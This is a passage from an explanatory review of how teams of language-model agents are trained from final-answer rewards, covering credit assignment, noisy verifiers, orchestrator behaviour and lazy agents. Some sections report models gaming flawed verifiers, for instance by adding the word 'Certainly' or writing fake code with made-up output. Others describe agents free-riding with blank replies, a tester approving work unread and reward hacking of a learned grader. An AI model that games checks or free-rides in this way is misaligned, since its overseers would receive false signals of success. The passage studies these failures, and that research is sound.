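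They also prove that a rule using only single-decision information can lose half the attainable gain. The proof pairs two problems in which that information is identical. In the example, suppose a second team also scores 0.58 with either worker alone but scores 0.32 with both. A rule based only on the two losses of 0.02 must treat both teams the same way. Adding both workers lowers the second team's score from 0.60 to 0.32, while adding neither gives up a gain of 0.20 for the first team. Even a rule that chooses at random must lose at least 0.10 on average with one of the teams. This is a worst case, not an estimate of what training usually loses.

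IAPO fits its update to the single and pair terms together. The update multiplies the probability of each decision by 1 + η*u*, where *u* is a learned score between −1 and 1 and the step size η is at most 1. The method then collects new runs and accepts the update only if a cautious lower estimate of the gain is above zero.

No probability can more than double in one update, so the profiler and tuner couldn't rise far enough from 5 percent for the pair to raise the score. Liu and Xiong therefore add "leaps", which are complete plans that the method tries directly, however rarely the current policy follows them. This helps because, at 5 percent each, the profiler and tuner appear together in only one run out of 400. If all other runs pass 60 percent of the time, their theory implies that any method that waits for the pair to appear needs at least 1,900 runs for an even chance of confirming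 the gain, with a 5 percent risk of detecting a gain that isn't there. At 1 percent each, it needs at least 48,000. Deliberately making about 80 runs with the pair and 80 without would usually be enough to confirm it.

To test the pair terms, Liu and Xiong also trained an otherwise identical version of IAPO without them. The workers were copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and each problem was hidden among 30 to 90 others, so the task included finding the right text. The table shows the results of running each trained team once per problem.

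| Benchmark | Accuracy with pair terms (%) | Accuracy without (%) | Tokens with pair terms | Tokens without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP (coding) | 81.1 | 63.8 | 5,100 | 15,700 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 83.7 | 76.5 | 9,900 | 18,100 |
| DROP (reading) | 69.2 | 67.9 | 11,500 | 20,100 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 78.1 | 77.4 | 5,600 | 9,700 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 37.7 | 37.6 | 5,600 | 15,200 |

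The 17-point gap on MBPP, described earlier, came from the missing test-and-repair step. Omitting the same step lowered the HumanEval score by 7 points. On the other three benchmarks, removing the pair terms lowered accuracy only a little but greatly increased computation, for a reason much like the one in the profiler example. An analyst that reads only selected evidence lowered accuracy on every benchmark when called alone, so the version without pair terms never chose it. The analyst helped when called right after the worker that finds the evidence. The version without pair terms instead called another worker to read the whole document, which took more computation.

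How much the score drops depends on how heavily training penalizes token use. When Liu and Xiong trained with the higher of their two token penalties, removing the pair terms lowered scores by 13 points on both GSM8K and HumanEval, but by only 3 on MBPP.

These results show that real teams contain complementary steps that single-decision credit misses. They are weaker evidence about ordinary training, because each IAPO run made only one round of updates, from a policy that initially chose evenly among the available options. Most developers update many times and re-estimate credit as they go. The coding teams also had only 432 possible plans, few enough to rank them all, whereas an orchestrator that writes its own instructions has no fixed list to rank. Pair terms can also miss larger gains. In a toy problem where the team needed at least three of six contributions, the update approved using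 pair terms was worth only 0.087, while one found using whole runs was worth 0.356.

### How many runs a small gain takes

Noise matters most for modest improvements, and many useful habits are modest. Suppose that calling the tester changes a pass rate of about 60 percent by 2 points. A standard test needs the following number of runs with the call, and the same number without it:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 0.02² ≈ 9,400

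The figures 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5 percent risk of seeing a difference that isn't there and an 80 percent chance of detecting one that is. Now let the verifier flip 10 percent of its verdicts at random. The measured pass rate falls to 58 percent and the 2-point gain shrinks to 1.6 points, so the test needs about 14,900 runs on each side, nearly 60 percent more. An uneven split between the branches costs more still:

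| Share of runs with the call | Total runs, accurate verifier | Total runs, 10% of verdicts flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18,800 | 29,800 |
| 5% | 99,000 | 157,000 |

By comparison, Liu and Xiong based each update on 6,400 runs. Comparing runs on the same exercise, as GRPO does, lowers these totals because differences in difficulty between exercises no longer add noise.

However, each training update changes the model based on weak evidence, whether or not that evidence is statistically significant. Later updates can correct the mistakes as long as both branches keep appearing. But a run of bad luck can make a slightly helpful call rare, and then the evidence that would make it common again arrives far more slowly.

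### When the verifier makes mistakes

Randomly flipping a verifier's verdicts shrinks every difference in average score by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models this for training methods that compare answers within a group, such as GRPO. It predicts that training reaches the same final accuracy as with a perfect verifier, but takes longer, as long as the verifier accepts right answers more often than wrong ones.

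Experiments mostly agree, although real training stops before reaching the eventual result. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO while deliberately corrupting the verifier's verdicts. The average score over six benchmarks was 48.4 with a clean verifier, 47.8 when the verifier rejected 10 percent of right answers, and 46.8 when it accepted 10 percent of wrong ones.

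Mistakes that follow a pattern are more dangerous than random ones. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models to add and subtract decimal numbers, and planted specific faults in an otherwise perfect verifier. Random errors delayed learning but had little effect on the final result, even when the verifier rejected half of all right answers. Rejecting right answers written in a certain format also only caused a delay, because the models learned to avoid that format.

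Accepting wrong answers did lasting harm. A verifier that accepted near misses was passing almost every wrong answer by about step 50, and learning stalled. When the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the models added the word, kept doing mostly correct arithmetic and stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", the models learned to write fake code with made-up output, and accuracy fell almost to zero. The overall error rate didn't predict whether training would plateau or collapse. One lopsided fault caused a collapse, while a symmetrical version with a higher error rate caused only a plateau.

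These experiments used single models. In a team, a similar danger arises when the verifier's mistakes depend on how the agents interact. Suppose that test-and-repair produces a right answer 62 percent of the time and a vote among several coders does so 60 percent of the time. If the verifier flips 10 percent of its verdicts at random, the measured rates are 59.6 and 58 percent, and test-and-repair still ranks first. But suppose the unit tests contain a common misreading of the exercise. A vote tends to settle on common misreadings, so the tests might accept a tenth of its wrong answers and none of the wrong answers from test-and-repair. Voting then scores 64 percent and ranks above test-and-repair, although the verifier is wrong in only 4 percent of voting runs. More runs would make the trainer more confident in the wrong ranking.

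A verifier that rejects correct answers may also harm a team more than a single model. Egashira and colleagues' models could change their own formatting, but an orchestrator with fixed workers can't retrain a worker whose correct answers are rejected for their format. If it also can't write instructions that correct the format, it can only learn to stop calling that worker.

Researchers have tried to correct for wrong verdicts. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this work, describes a method that sends about a tenth of rejected answers to a small second verifier, estimates how often the main one wrongly rejects, and uses that estimate to adjust the training signal. The method raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when rejections depended on format, and by 1.2 to 2.8 points with real verifiers. It failed when wrong labels followed the model's own mistakes, even when researchers gave it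 the true error rates. This resembles the voting example, where the tests and the coders share a misreading.

### Help that the beneficiary can't see

Assigning credit is even harder when several agents learn at once and an agent can't see that another has helped it. Malenfant and Richards, in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026), compare this to a neighbour leaving a parking space free. The driver who finds the space never learns that someone chose not to take it.

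They built a small grid world to study the problem. Two agents each have a locked door, but there is only one key. An agent earns 0.5 for opening its own door, and both earn another 1.0 if both doors open within 150 steps, so the first agent to use the key has to drop it for the other. Each agent sees only the nine squares around it, so an agent that finds the key can't tell whether its partner left it there or nobody has touched it. An agent loses nothing by dropping the key after using it, but it gains only if its partner has already learned to find the key and use it. As with the profiler and the tuner, one agent's good decision depends on another decision that training may not yet have taught.

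Malenfant and Richards compared nine learning algorithms over ten repetitions each. Several were designed to divide credit within a team, including COMA, which estimates how the result would have changed if one agent had acted differently, and QMIX, which learns how individual values combine into a team value. With every algorithm, the trained agents ended up opening both doors less often than agents that moved at random. Some still learned to open their own doors, but agents trained with COMA, QMIX and two related methods lost that ability too. Telling the agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key didn't help.

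When each agent also received a record of its own last action, the simplest method, a plain policy gradient, learned to share the key far more often than chance, though its success varied widely. The other algorithms tested with this record still failed. An agent that remembers its own actions can connect dropping a key with a later reward, even if it never sees what its partner did.

To make success more reliable, Malenfant and Richards derived a correction to the policy gradient. The usual update treats the partner's behaviour as fixed, even though the partner is also learning. The correction adds an estimate of how the partner's changing policy affects the shared reward. A simpler version, called self-correction, uses the agent's own policy in place of the partner's, because both agents have the same best policy in this task. Over 26,000 episodes, self-correction gave the steadiest results,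 varying less than plain policy gradients and LOLA, an older method that models how the other agent learns. But it requires the designer to split the reward into individual and shared parts, and a single pass or fail for the whole team doesn't provide that split.

A grid world with two agents differs greatly from a team of language models, which can explain what they are doing and keep longer records. A central orchestrator also sees every call it makes, so much of the help in such a team is visible to the policy that training updates. But some help consists of not doing something, and a log of calls and messages records only what agents did. If one coder leaves a shared file alone so that another can finish editing it, the log contains no event that training could credit.

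## What do orchestrators trained on final answers learn to do?

The calculations above cover only possible effects of training. The fullest accounts of how it has changed actual teams come from Dang and colleagues, who developed the puppeteer, and Nielsen and colleagues, who developed the Conductor. Both groups tracked changes in how their agents interacted. Dang and colleagues penalized the puppeteer for computation, whereas Nielsen and colleagues let the Conductor use up to five steps without penalty, so the Conductor is the better test of rewarding the final answer alone.

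### A team that learned to do less

Each of the puppeteer's workers combines a language model with a way of reasoning, such as splitting up the task or criticising a draft, and sometimes with a tool such as web search. The puppeteer can follow up to three lines of work in parallel, and a majority vote combines the results. A finished run earns a quality score, which is 1 or 0 when the task has a correct answer and anything in between when it is open-ended. Dang and colleagues then subtract a charge for every step:

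charge for step *t* = λ × *F* × log(1 + *t*/φ)

Here *F* is the computation used in the step, φ is the maximum number of steps and λ is 0.1. With a limit of four steps, the penalty for the same computation is about 3.1 times as large in the last step as in the first. Checking comes after planning, so a check carries a larger penalty than a plan of the same length.

Like GRPO, the training algorithm, REINFORCE, credits every decision in a run with the same overall result.

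Dang and colleagues tested a pool of large models, such as GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-3.1-405B, and a pool of small models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They also tested teams in which every worker used the same model. The table compares quality scores from an early and a late phase of training.

| Workers | GSM-Hard (arithmetic) | MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | SRDD (writing software) | CommonGen-Hard (writing sentences) | Average |
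|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, mixed | 0.660 → 0.700 | 0.740 → 0.830 | 0.619 → 0.764 | 0.738 → 0.799 | 0.689 → 0.773 |
| Large, one model | 0.540 → 0.610 | 0.691 → 0.760 | 0.626 → 0.770 | 0.811 → 0.842 | 0.667 → 0.745 |
| Small, mixed | 0.560 → 0.540 | 0.570 → 0.630 | 0.665 → 0.627 | 0.714 → 0.733 | 0.627 → 0.632 |
| Small, one model | 0.247 → 0.480 | 0.450 → 0.520 | 0.698 → 0.725 | 0.632 → 0.734 | 0.507 → 0.615 |

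Token use fell during training in almost every setting. With large models, the puppeteer mostly saved tokens by ending runs sooner. With small models, it used about as many workers per run as before but chose ones that used fewer tokens, apparently because weak workers need more steps to reach a reliable answer.

### Did the puppeteer cut waste?

For the large models, the simplest explanation is that the puppeteer learned to drop work that wasn't needed for the score. Scores rose on all four tests while the number of active workers fell. Longer chains and more parallel lines of work also added redundancy and computation, and sometimes lowered accuracy.

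But some of the calls that disappeared may have improved accuracy slightly, though not enough to offset the penalty for making them. Dang and colleagues suggest that removing the penalty might improve performance further but make the collaboration much larger.

The results for the mixed team of small models are harder to explain as waste-cutting. Its software score fell from 0.665 to 0.627, while the team that used only Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.725. The mixed pool contained that same model, so the puppeteer apparently had a better way of working available and didn't learn it. The score captured the loss, so unmeasured value can't explain it. Possible causes are poor credit assignment, too little training (Dang and colleagues used only 200 samples and say this may have been too few) or savings that outweighed the lost quality. The drop on GSM-Hard is too small to interpret, since a difference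 of 0.02 on 200 questions would be well within chance.

These results can't show whether the puppeteer also removed help that the score ignores. The SRDD score combines completeness, whether the program runs and whether it matches the request. If a critic used to warn that a requirement was ambiguous, dropping the critic would save tokens and leave all three unchanged. Dang and colleagues judged the trained team by the same kind of score that they used to train it, so the rise from 0.619 to 0.764 could have happened whether or not the team lost such warnings.

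A fixed charge also eliminates more second opinions as workers improve, because a second opinion adds less accuracy when the first answer is usually right. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in MaAS, a system that learns how often to use each of several ways of working and takes cost into account. With GPT-5 as the worker, on a test that requires searching through a large collection of documents, 74.2 percent of MaAS's calls were single direct questions to the model, and it made only 1.4 calls per query. On graduate-level science questions, where the options hardly differed in cost, it made six calls per query and spread them almost evenly over the options. The paper attributes both results to the small differences in accuracy between options when the underlying model is strong. The policy then favors lower-cost options if costs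 differ, and otherwise stays near its starting point.

### Hubs and loops

As the puppeteer learned, it also concentrated work on a few "hub" workers, especially in the pool of large models. Cycles, in which a run returns to a worker that has already acted, became more common. Dang and colleagues interpret these cycles as mutual checking and repeated refinement. In one of their examples, several separate chains of work become fewer paths with loops, and an exchange between two workers becomes one worker reasoning alone.

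Cycles are partly a by-product of hubs. If an orchestrator picks a worker at random for each of four steps, at least one worker appears more than once in 27 percent of runs with a pool of 20 workers and in 91 percent with a pool of four, even if no worker checks anything.

Graph density, the measure of concentration, has a similar weakness. It is the number of links between workers divided by the number possible. A chain of four different workers has 3 of 12 possible links, a density of 0.25. If the orchestrator stops after two workers, the team has 1 of 2 possible links, so the density rises to 0.5 even though the team has exchanged fewer messages. The trends could therefore reflect a team that reviews its work more or one that has fewer members. To tell which, researchers would have to read the messages and see whether a returning worker had learned anything from the others.

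### Planning and checking without a reward for either

The Conductor, a model with 7 billion parameters, writes its whole plan before any worker starts. Its seven workers included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, but the Conductor received only a number for each, so it had to learn from results what each worker was good at.

Nielsen and colleagues used three rewards: 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for a wrong one, and 0 for a plan that their software couldn't read. They trained for 200 iterations on 960 problems from mathematics, coding and general reasoning. Each iteration ran 64 plans for each of four questions, for a total of 51,200 runs.

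Early in training, the Conductor gave sensible instructions but made little use of collaboration. By the end, it appointed planners, told workers to share their reasoning, and had later workers verify and refine the result. It also learned to divide the work. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, its best plans had Gemini and Claude work out the approach and GPT-5 write the code. Earlier plans that used GPT-5 as the planner did far worse.

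The team outscored each of its members. When every model had the same short output limit, the team averaged 72.4 percent over four tests, compared with 64.1 for the best single worker. When the models could reason at full length, the lead was smaller, with averages of 77.3 and 74.8 over seven tests. The lead was tiny on some tests, such as BigCodeBench, where 0.35 points is about half a task out of 148 programming tasks.

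This is the strongest evidence that useful collaboration can come from outcome reward alone, and the set-up helps to explain the result. The Conductor's plans had at most five steps, so there were few decisions to divide the credit among. Each question was run 64 times, which made luck matter much less than it would with eight runs. The workers were also strong enough that a reasonable plan often succeeded, so the Conductor had plenty of successes to learn from. An orchestrator that directs 1,500 steps lacks the first two advantages, though it may have the third.

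More surprisingly, the Conductor's plans averaged only three steps, although nothing in the reward penalised extra ones. One likely reason is that only the last worker's output counts, so an unnecessary reviewer can spoil a correct answer. When Nielsen and colleagues had an untrained GPT-5 direct the team, it sometimes gave a weaker model the final check, and that model often broke the required format. An outcome reward therefore discourages some unnecessary calls even without a penalty for computation. The example plans in the Conductor's prompt may also have influenced plan length, since two of them had three and four steps.

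### How much did training add?

Those example plans also make it less clear that planning and checking emerged by themselves. The Conductor's prompt included a statement that a step could refine the previous answer, along with four complete plans from earlier training runs, some with verification steps. Nielsen and colleagues retrained the Conductor without the examples. They also retrained it separately without the ability to write instructions, so every worker was told only to solve the question. The table compares the results, all under the short output limit.

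| Team | MATH500 | MMLU | RLPR | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single worker on each test | 85.3 | 91.5 | 39.6 | 57.5 |
| Conductor without example plans | 82.0 | 92.7 | 41.5 | 54.9 |
| Conductor without written instructions | 88.5 | 92.8 | 42.0 | 58.6 |
| Full Conductor | 89.3 | 93.1 | 42.6 | 64.3 |

Without the examples, the same reward produced a team that scored below its best member on mathematics and coding. Training can only strengthen patterns that the Conductor tries, and the examples led it to try good ones from the start. The Conductor did more than copy the examples, since examples from other subjects worked better than examples from the training subjects (64.3 percent against 58.3 on LiveCodeBench). Nielsen and colleagues suspect that the Conductor repeats a plan when the example resembles the question and explores more when it doesn't.

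They also gave the Conductor's job to larger models that had no training for it. In this comparison the models could reason at full length.

| Orchestrator | Workers available | LiveCodeBench | AIME25 | BigCodeBench | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, untrained for the job | All seven | 50.9 | 76.7 | 34.5 | 77.8 |
| GPT-5, untrained for the job | Best three | 67.4 | 93.3 | 33.1 | 86.4 |
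| Gemini 2.5 Pro, untrained for the job | Best three | 70.3 | 93.3 | 35.1 | 87.6 |
| Conductor | All seven | 83.9 | 93.3 | 37.9 | 87.5 |

Most of the Conductor's lead over Gemini is on LiveCodeBench, and its training questions included older LiveCodeBench problems. On the other three tests, which it had not trained on, the Conductor averages 72.9 and Gemini 72.0. A capable general model can already plan, delegate and check work. Training on results added accurate information about the workers, which the general models lacked. GPT-5 relied too much on the weaker workers, and neither GPT-5 nor Gemini accounted for Claude being comparatively poor at LiveCodeBench problems. The Conductor's results are still impressive, because it matched them with a much smaller model that is cheaper to run.

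### Is more checking a bias or good practice?

The Conductor was trained on checkable answers, but it doesn't verify every answer. It seems to add checks where they are likely to help. On LiveCodeBench, it often used three or four workers to plan, implement and check a solution. On MMLU, which mainly tests factual knowledge, it typically used one or two steps. Nielsen and colleagues show one reading-comprehension question that it passed to a single worker with no check.

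MAS-Orchestra, another orchestrator trained by reinforcement learning, looks more like the reflex. It chooses among four types of worker. One answers directly and one takes a vote over several attempts. A "Reflexion" worker criticises and revises its own answer, and a "Debate" worker stages an argument between several answers. Jwalapuram and colleagues counted its choices on five sets of tasks:

| Tasks | Debate | Reflexion | Vote or direct answer |
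|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 85% | 15% | None |
| Advanced mathematics | 79% | 21% | None |
| Document search | 61% | 39% | None |
| Bug fixes | 44% | 56% | Under 1% |
| Finance puzzles | 29% | 71% | None |

The policy chose the two elaborate types for almost every call. Voting over five attempts by a single model usually did about as well with far less computation, so much of this checking was unnecessary. Jwalapuram and colleagues conclude that the policy ignores difficulty, since it used Debate more on the science questions than on the harder mathematics. But it did respond to the kind of task, shifting from Debate to Reflexion on the finance puzzles. The researchers counted its choices only after training, so part of the preference may have existed before training.

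What a check tests for matters as much as how often it happens. On one BigCodeBench task, the user wanted a bar chart with a particular title, and GPT-5 kept adding details to it. The Conductor assigned the much smaller Qwen3-32B to check the format as the last step, and the team passed. This correction was right because the user had specified the title. But the same reward would favour a worker that removes extra information whenever a test would reject it, even if a user would have been glad to see it.

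Training on final answers can reward explanations that help other workers. A smaller Conductor, with 3 billion parameters, received a mathematics question with instructions to give only the final result and no explanation. It passed this restriction on to its first worker, so the worker that had to verify the answer received no reasoning to check. The larger Conductor learned to ask workers to show their reasoning, because that helped the next worker and raised the score. Explaining the answer to the user brought no such benefit, since the instructions ruled out explanations and only the last worker's output reached the user. If a worker doubted the result at step two, the user would learn of it only if the last worker broke the requested format.

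The Conductor's verification also helped on tests outside its training set, which counts against the idea that it had learned tricks for particular graders. But those tests also have answer keys or unit tests, so they show only that the habit carries over to other checkable work, not whether a plan that ends in a verifier helps someone who wants advice on an open question.

### When concentration makes sense

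Most orchestrators end up using a few of their workers for nearly everything. The 3-billion and 7-billion versions of the Conductor both settled on GPT-5, Gemini and Claude in the same proportions, and the larger version owed its higher scores to better instructions. Zhang describes a more extreme outcome as a recurring failure, in which an orchestrator sends nearly all work to one agent that happens to be slightly above average. (In a related failure, which Moonshot's training had to guard against, the orchestrator stops delegating at all.)

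When an orchestrator can't tell tasks apart, a reward for passing pushes it to call the better worker every time, however small that worker's lead, because the reward gives no credit for variety. Imagine 100 tasks that look alike to the orchestrator. Either worker would solve 45 of them, only worker A would solve another 17, only worker B would solve another 15, and neither would solve the remaining 23. The orchestrator passes 62 tasks if it always calls A and 60 if it always calls B, so its best policy is to always call A. If it could tell which worker would solve each task, it could pass 77. Relying on one worker therefore loses passes only if the orchestrator could predict from the task which worker will succeed.

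Routing requests among several models often adds little. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (2026) studied commercial routers, which send each request to one of several models. Even with perfect knowledge of each request's difficulty, choosing from more than two models added at most one percentage point. With a well-chosen pair, a router that avoided the usual mistakes was not measurably better than choosing at random. It is therefore sensible to use one or two good models when routing whole questions.

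Routers can also favor one model for bad reasons. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) describes trained routers that sent nearly every request to the smallest model, because that was the correct label for 79.3 percent of the examples. Removing information about the request didn't change their choices. On medical exam questions, the router scored 39.2 percent, while choosing the best model for each question would have scored about 83.3 percent. No real router could close that whole gap, because nobody knows in advance which model will be right. A survey, *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), cites work by Lai and Ye that found the opposite error. As budgets grow, routers that predict a score for each model pick the most expensive one too often, because small prediction errors decide between nearly tied candidates. All these routers learned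 from labels or predicted scores rather than a team's reward, so they show only that a router's heavy use of one model is weak evidence that the model is better.

Unlike a router, a team can have several models work on the same question, and the Conductor's results suggest that it was right to settle on three strong workers rather than one. When Nielsen and colleagues replaced every worker in its plans with GPT-5, the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 87.5 to 82.6 percent, and the BigCodeBench score fell from 37.9 to 33.5. The score on AIME25, where GPT-5 was already the strongest worker, didn't change.

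Relying on a few workers, even for good reason, can hurt results when circumstances change. The Conductor learned to favour GPT-5 on its training tasks, but GPT-5 was weak on BigCodeBench. Nielsen and colleagues trained a version that could see its team's first answer and write a second plan. On BigCodeBench, this version shifted work to Claude and Gemini, and its score rose from 37.8 to 40.0 percent. The original Conductor also rarely used the freely available models in its pool. After a short period of extra training with a random subset of workers for each question, it could combine those models well enough to beat Claude Sonnet 4 by almost 10 percent, and it performed just as well as before when it had only the strongest three workers. A little practice with different teams thus protects against depending on a few workers, at least where the verifier can score the results.

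### Collaboration that training did not find

Some teams trained on results have done worse than the Conductor's. *xRouter* (2025) describes an orchestrator that either answers a question itself or calls other models, with a reward that includes their cost. It greatly reduced costs at similar rates of success, but its developers found it hard to get sophisticated orchestration from small open models. The Conductor is also a small open model, but its prompt included example plans and its reward didn't penalize computation. These are two plausible reasons for the difference, though nobody has compared the two systems under the same conditions.

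Searching for a good team, rather than training one, can produce equally simple ones. AFlow tries many workflows and keeps those that score well on practice questions. Jwalapuram and colleagues examined 14 final workflows, and seven just repeated one prompt three times and combined the answers. Four of those seven did worse than an ordinary vote.

To find out whether the tasks or the methods were to blame, Jwalapuram and colleagues wrote 588 finance puzzles suited to a team. In each puzzle, the solver gets a month of share prices and a list of investors' trades, and must work out which investor could first, or last, have reached a given profit or loss. They then designed a team by hand. One worker turns the puzzle into a structured description, separate workers look up the prices and do the sums for each investor in parallel, and ordinary code compares the results. With GPT-5 as the model,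 this team solved 96.5 percent of the puzzles. A single GPT-5, with its answer chosen by a vote over five attempts, solved 57.0 percent. MAS-Orchestra solved six percentage points more than the single GPT-5, at nearly twice the cost.

The comparison favors the hand-built team, because the same people designed both the puzzles and the team. MAS-Orchestra also had to choose from its four types of worker, so it may not have been able to build the winning arrangement. Still, the gap of more than 30 points was in automatically checked answers, which the reward does measure, so the orchestrator would have received more reward if it had tried the better arrangement.

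## Why do some agents stop contributing, and does separate credit help?

In most of the systems described so far, only the orchestrator learned, and its workers stayed fixed. Developers can also train a team's agents together, so that a planner learns to plan for one particular solver while the solver learns to use its plans. Usually every agent then gets the same reward, based on the team's final answer. This allows free-riding, where an agent can contribute nothing and still get the reward whenever its partner succeeds.

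Suppose a solver ignores its partner's notes and passes five of eight runs, and the partner sends a blank message every time. With a shared reward, GRPO gives the blank messages an advantage of +0.77 in each of the five passing runs and −1.29 in each of the three failing ones. These sum to zero, so on average training neither encourages nor discourages blank messages. If real notes would raise the pass rate, training should slowly favour them, but only while the partner still writes some.

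The problem lasts when the agents adapt to each other. Suppose a planner can either solve the whole problem itself or write only a plan. If it solves the problem, the team passes 70 percent of the time, whatever the solver does. If it writes only a plan, the team passes 80 percent of the time when the solver does the work and never when the solver returns a blank. If the solver works in a share *r* of runs, planning passes 0.8*r* of the time, which beats 0.7 only when *r* is above 0.875. If *r* starts at 0.5, training pushes the planner to solve everything. After that, the solver's work no longer affects the score, so training doesn't push the solver to work more often. This is the same problem as in the profiler and tuner example, but with two learners instead of two calls.

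### A partner that went quiet

*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found such "lazy agents" in ReMA, a method for training two agents on mathematics. (This is not the Zhang who wrote the surveys cited earlier.) ReMA's meta-thinking agent breaks up the problem, sets goals and monitors progress, and its reasoning agent does the calculations. They take turns until the meta-thinking agent ends the run. Both agents are the same model with different instructions, and every turn gets the same advantage, calculated from the final answer.

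In one run, a team had to count the arrangements of the letters in ELLIPSE. The meta-thinking agent noticed the repeated L but missed the repeated E, so it calculated 7!/2! = 2,520 instead of 7!/(2! × 2!) = 1,260. The reasoning agent returned a blank, then copied 2,520 when its partner ended the run. In a team trained with the remedy described below, the meta-thinking agent asked which letters repeat, and the reasoning agent found both pairs.

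Zhang and colleagues measured each agent's influence, because searching for blank messages would miss an agent that only rephrases its partner's work. They blocked the model's attention to one message and used KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, to calculate how much its predictions for the next message changed. Before training, both agents had substantial influence. During ReMA training, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly, then fell almost to zero, while its partner's grew.

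Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, was 75.0 percent before training and 74.4 percent after. The difference is three problems and could easily be chance, but training brought no gain. Instructions forbidding blank or trivial replies raised accuracy to 75.6 percent and narrowed the gap in influence without closing it.

An agent's low influence doesn't prove that the team has lost anything, because a correct confirmation may change nothing and a wrong calculation stated confidently can affect everything after it. If one agent can do the whole job well, the other's silence saves computation. The evidence of a loss is better for ReMA, whose trained team averaged lower scores than a single agent trained with GRPO at all three model sizes tested.

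### Does the training objective favour inactivity?

Zhang and colleagues put part of the blame on a detail of ReMA's objective, which divides each run's training signal by its number of turns so that long runs don't dominate. If *Z* is the undivided push on a decision and *T* is the number of turns in the run, the update applies

*g* = *Z* ÷ *T*

When a short and a long continuation from the same point earn the same reward, the short one gets the stronger push unless the long one's *Z* is larger by at least the ratio of their lengths. With equal *Z*, a passing run of two turns gets three times the push of a passing run of six. Over the first 20 training steps, runs with blank or copied replies had fewer turns than the others, so dividing by length could have reinforced such replies.

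This explanation is incomplete. Zhang and colleagues argue that the objective also penalises short runs less when they fail, but their formula penalises them more. A failing run of two turns gets three times the penalty of a failing run of six. If short and long continuations pass equally often, the rewards and penalties for each cancel on average, whatever the value of *T*. The division therefore doesn't create a preference for short runs by itself. It can strengthen one only where short runs already do better than the rest of the group, which may well happen early in training, when a small model gets confused by long exchanges.

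### Rewarding influence

The proposed remedy, Dr. MAMR, stops dividing by the number of turns, rewards messages for their influence, and lets the reasoning agent start again.

To estimate influence during training, Dr. MAMR deletes a message from the history and checks how much the probability of the next message changes. A single run shows only one wording of an idea, so the method averages the result over messages with nearly the same meaning in other runs. (The printed formula subtracts in an order that gives a negative score to a message that made the next one more likely, which is the opposite of the stated aim.)

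Fresh starts deal with a side effect of more conversation. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Laban and colleagues, who found that language models do worse when a task arrives in pieces, probably because they commit to early guesses. Dr. MAMR's reasoning agent can write a restart marker that discards its own earlier replies. If the final answer is right, the restart earns +1 when hiding those replies makes the answer more probable and −1 when it makes the answer less probable. If the final answer is wrong, the signs swap. The advantage of each step is then

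outcome advantage + 0.1 × influence + 0.1 × restart reward

with each part put on a common scale. The table shows average accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Model size | Single agent, GRPO | Untrained team | ReMA | Dr. MAMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7 | 30.6 | 42.6 | 48.1 |
| 7 billion | 55.1 | 50.2 | 52.0 | 58.4 |
| 14 billion | 58.1 | 55.4 | 57.2 | 62.5 |

On OlympiadBench, one of the harder sets, the 7-billion team scored 52.3 percent. It scored 50.6 percent without restarts, 47.9 percent with the division by turns restored, and 45.3 percent without the influence reward. The division therefore seemed to lower the score, though the theory doesn't fully explain why.

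More active collaboration may not explain the whole improvement. ReMA's training broke down after about 150 steps, with its reward falling to zero, so Dr. MAMR may have helped partly by keeping training stable. Dr. MAMR's model was also trained beforehand on worked examples of restarts prepared with GPT-4o, and the ReMA teams apparently were not.

The influence bonus also rewards agents for affecting each other, whether or not the effect is good, though its small weight of 0.1 limits this problem. Zhang and colleagues also tried grading each turn with a learned model, but training collapsed within about 30 steps. They attribute this to reward hacking, but they added the grader's score to the ratio of new to old probabilities instead of to the advantage, so the result is weak evidence about graders used in the normal way.

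### Comparing the team with and without an agent

Another approach keeps the final score as the only standard and works out each agent's share of it. Researchers on multi-agent learning developed the main ideas long before language-model teams existed. A difference reward compares the team's result *G* with the result if agent *i* had taken some default action, such as doing nothing:

*D*ᵢ = *G*(all actions) − *G*(all actions, with *i*'s replaced by the default)

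COMA, the method from 2018 that failed to teach key-sharing in Malenfant and Richards's grid world, replaces the fixed default with an average over everything the agent might have done:

*A*ᵢ = *Q*(all actions) − Σ π(*a*) × *Q*(*i* does *a*, others unchanged)

Here *Q* is a learned estimate of the final reward, π(*a*) is the probability that agent *i* takes action *a*, and the sum runs over all its possible actions.

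Suppose a tester runs real tests a quarter of the time and approves the program unread the rest of the time. The team passes 80 percent of the time after real tests and 60 percent after unread approval, the same rate as with no tester. COMA subtracts the average pass rate, 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.65, so real testing gets +0.15 and unread approval gets −0.05. A difference reward with silence as the default subtracts 0.60 instead, which gives +0.20 and 0. Only COMA gives unread approval a negative score, but real testing scores 0.20 higher under both rules, and learning depends on that gap.

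COMA suits games with a short list of moves. An agent that writes a paragraph has too many alternatives to average over.

Both rules judge one agent while the rest of the team stays in place. The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, considers every smaller team as well. For *n* agents it is

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

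where *S* runs over every group of agents that excludes *i*, |*S*| is the size of the group, and *v* is the score that a group achieves. The weights amount to letting the agents join in every possible order and averaging what each one adds on arrival.

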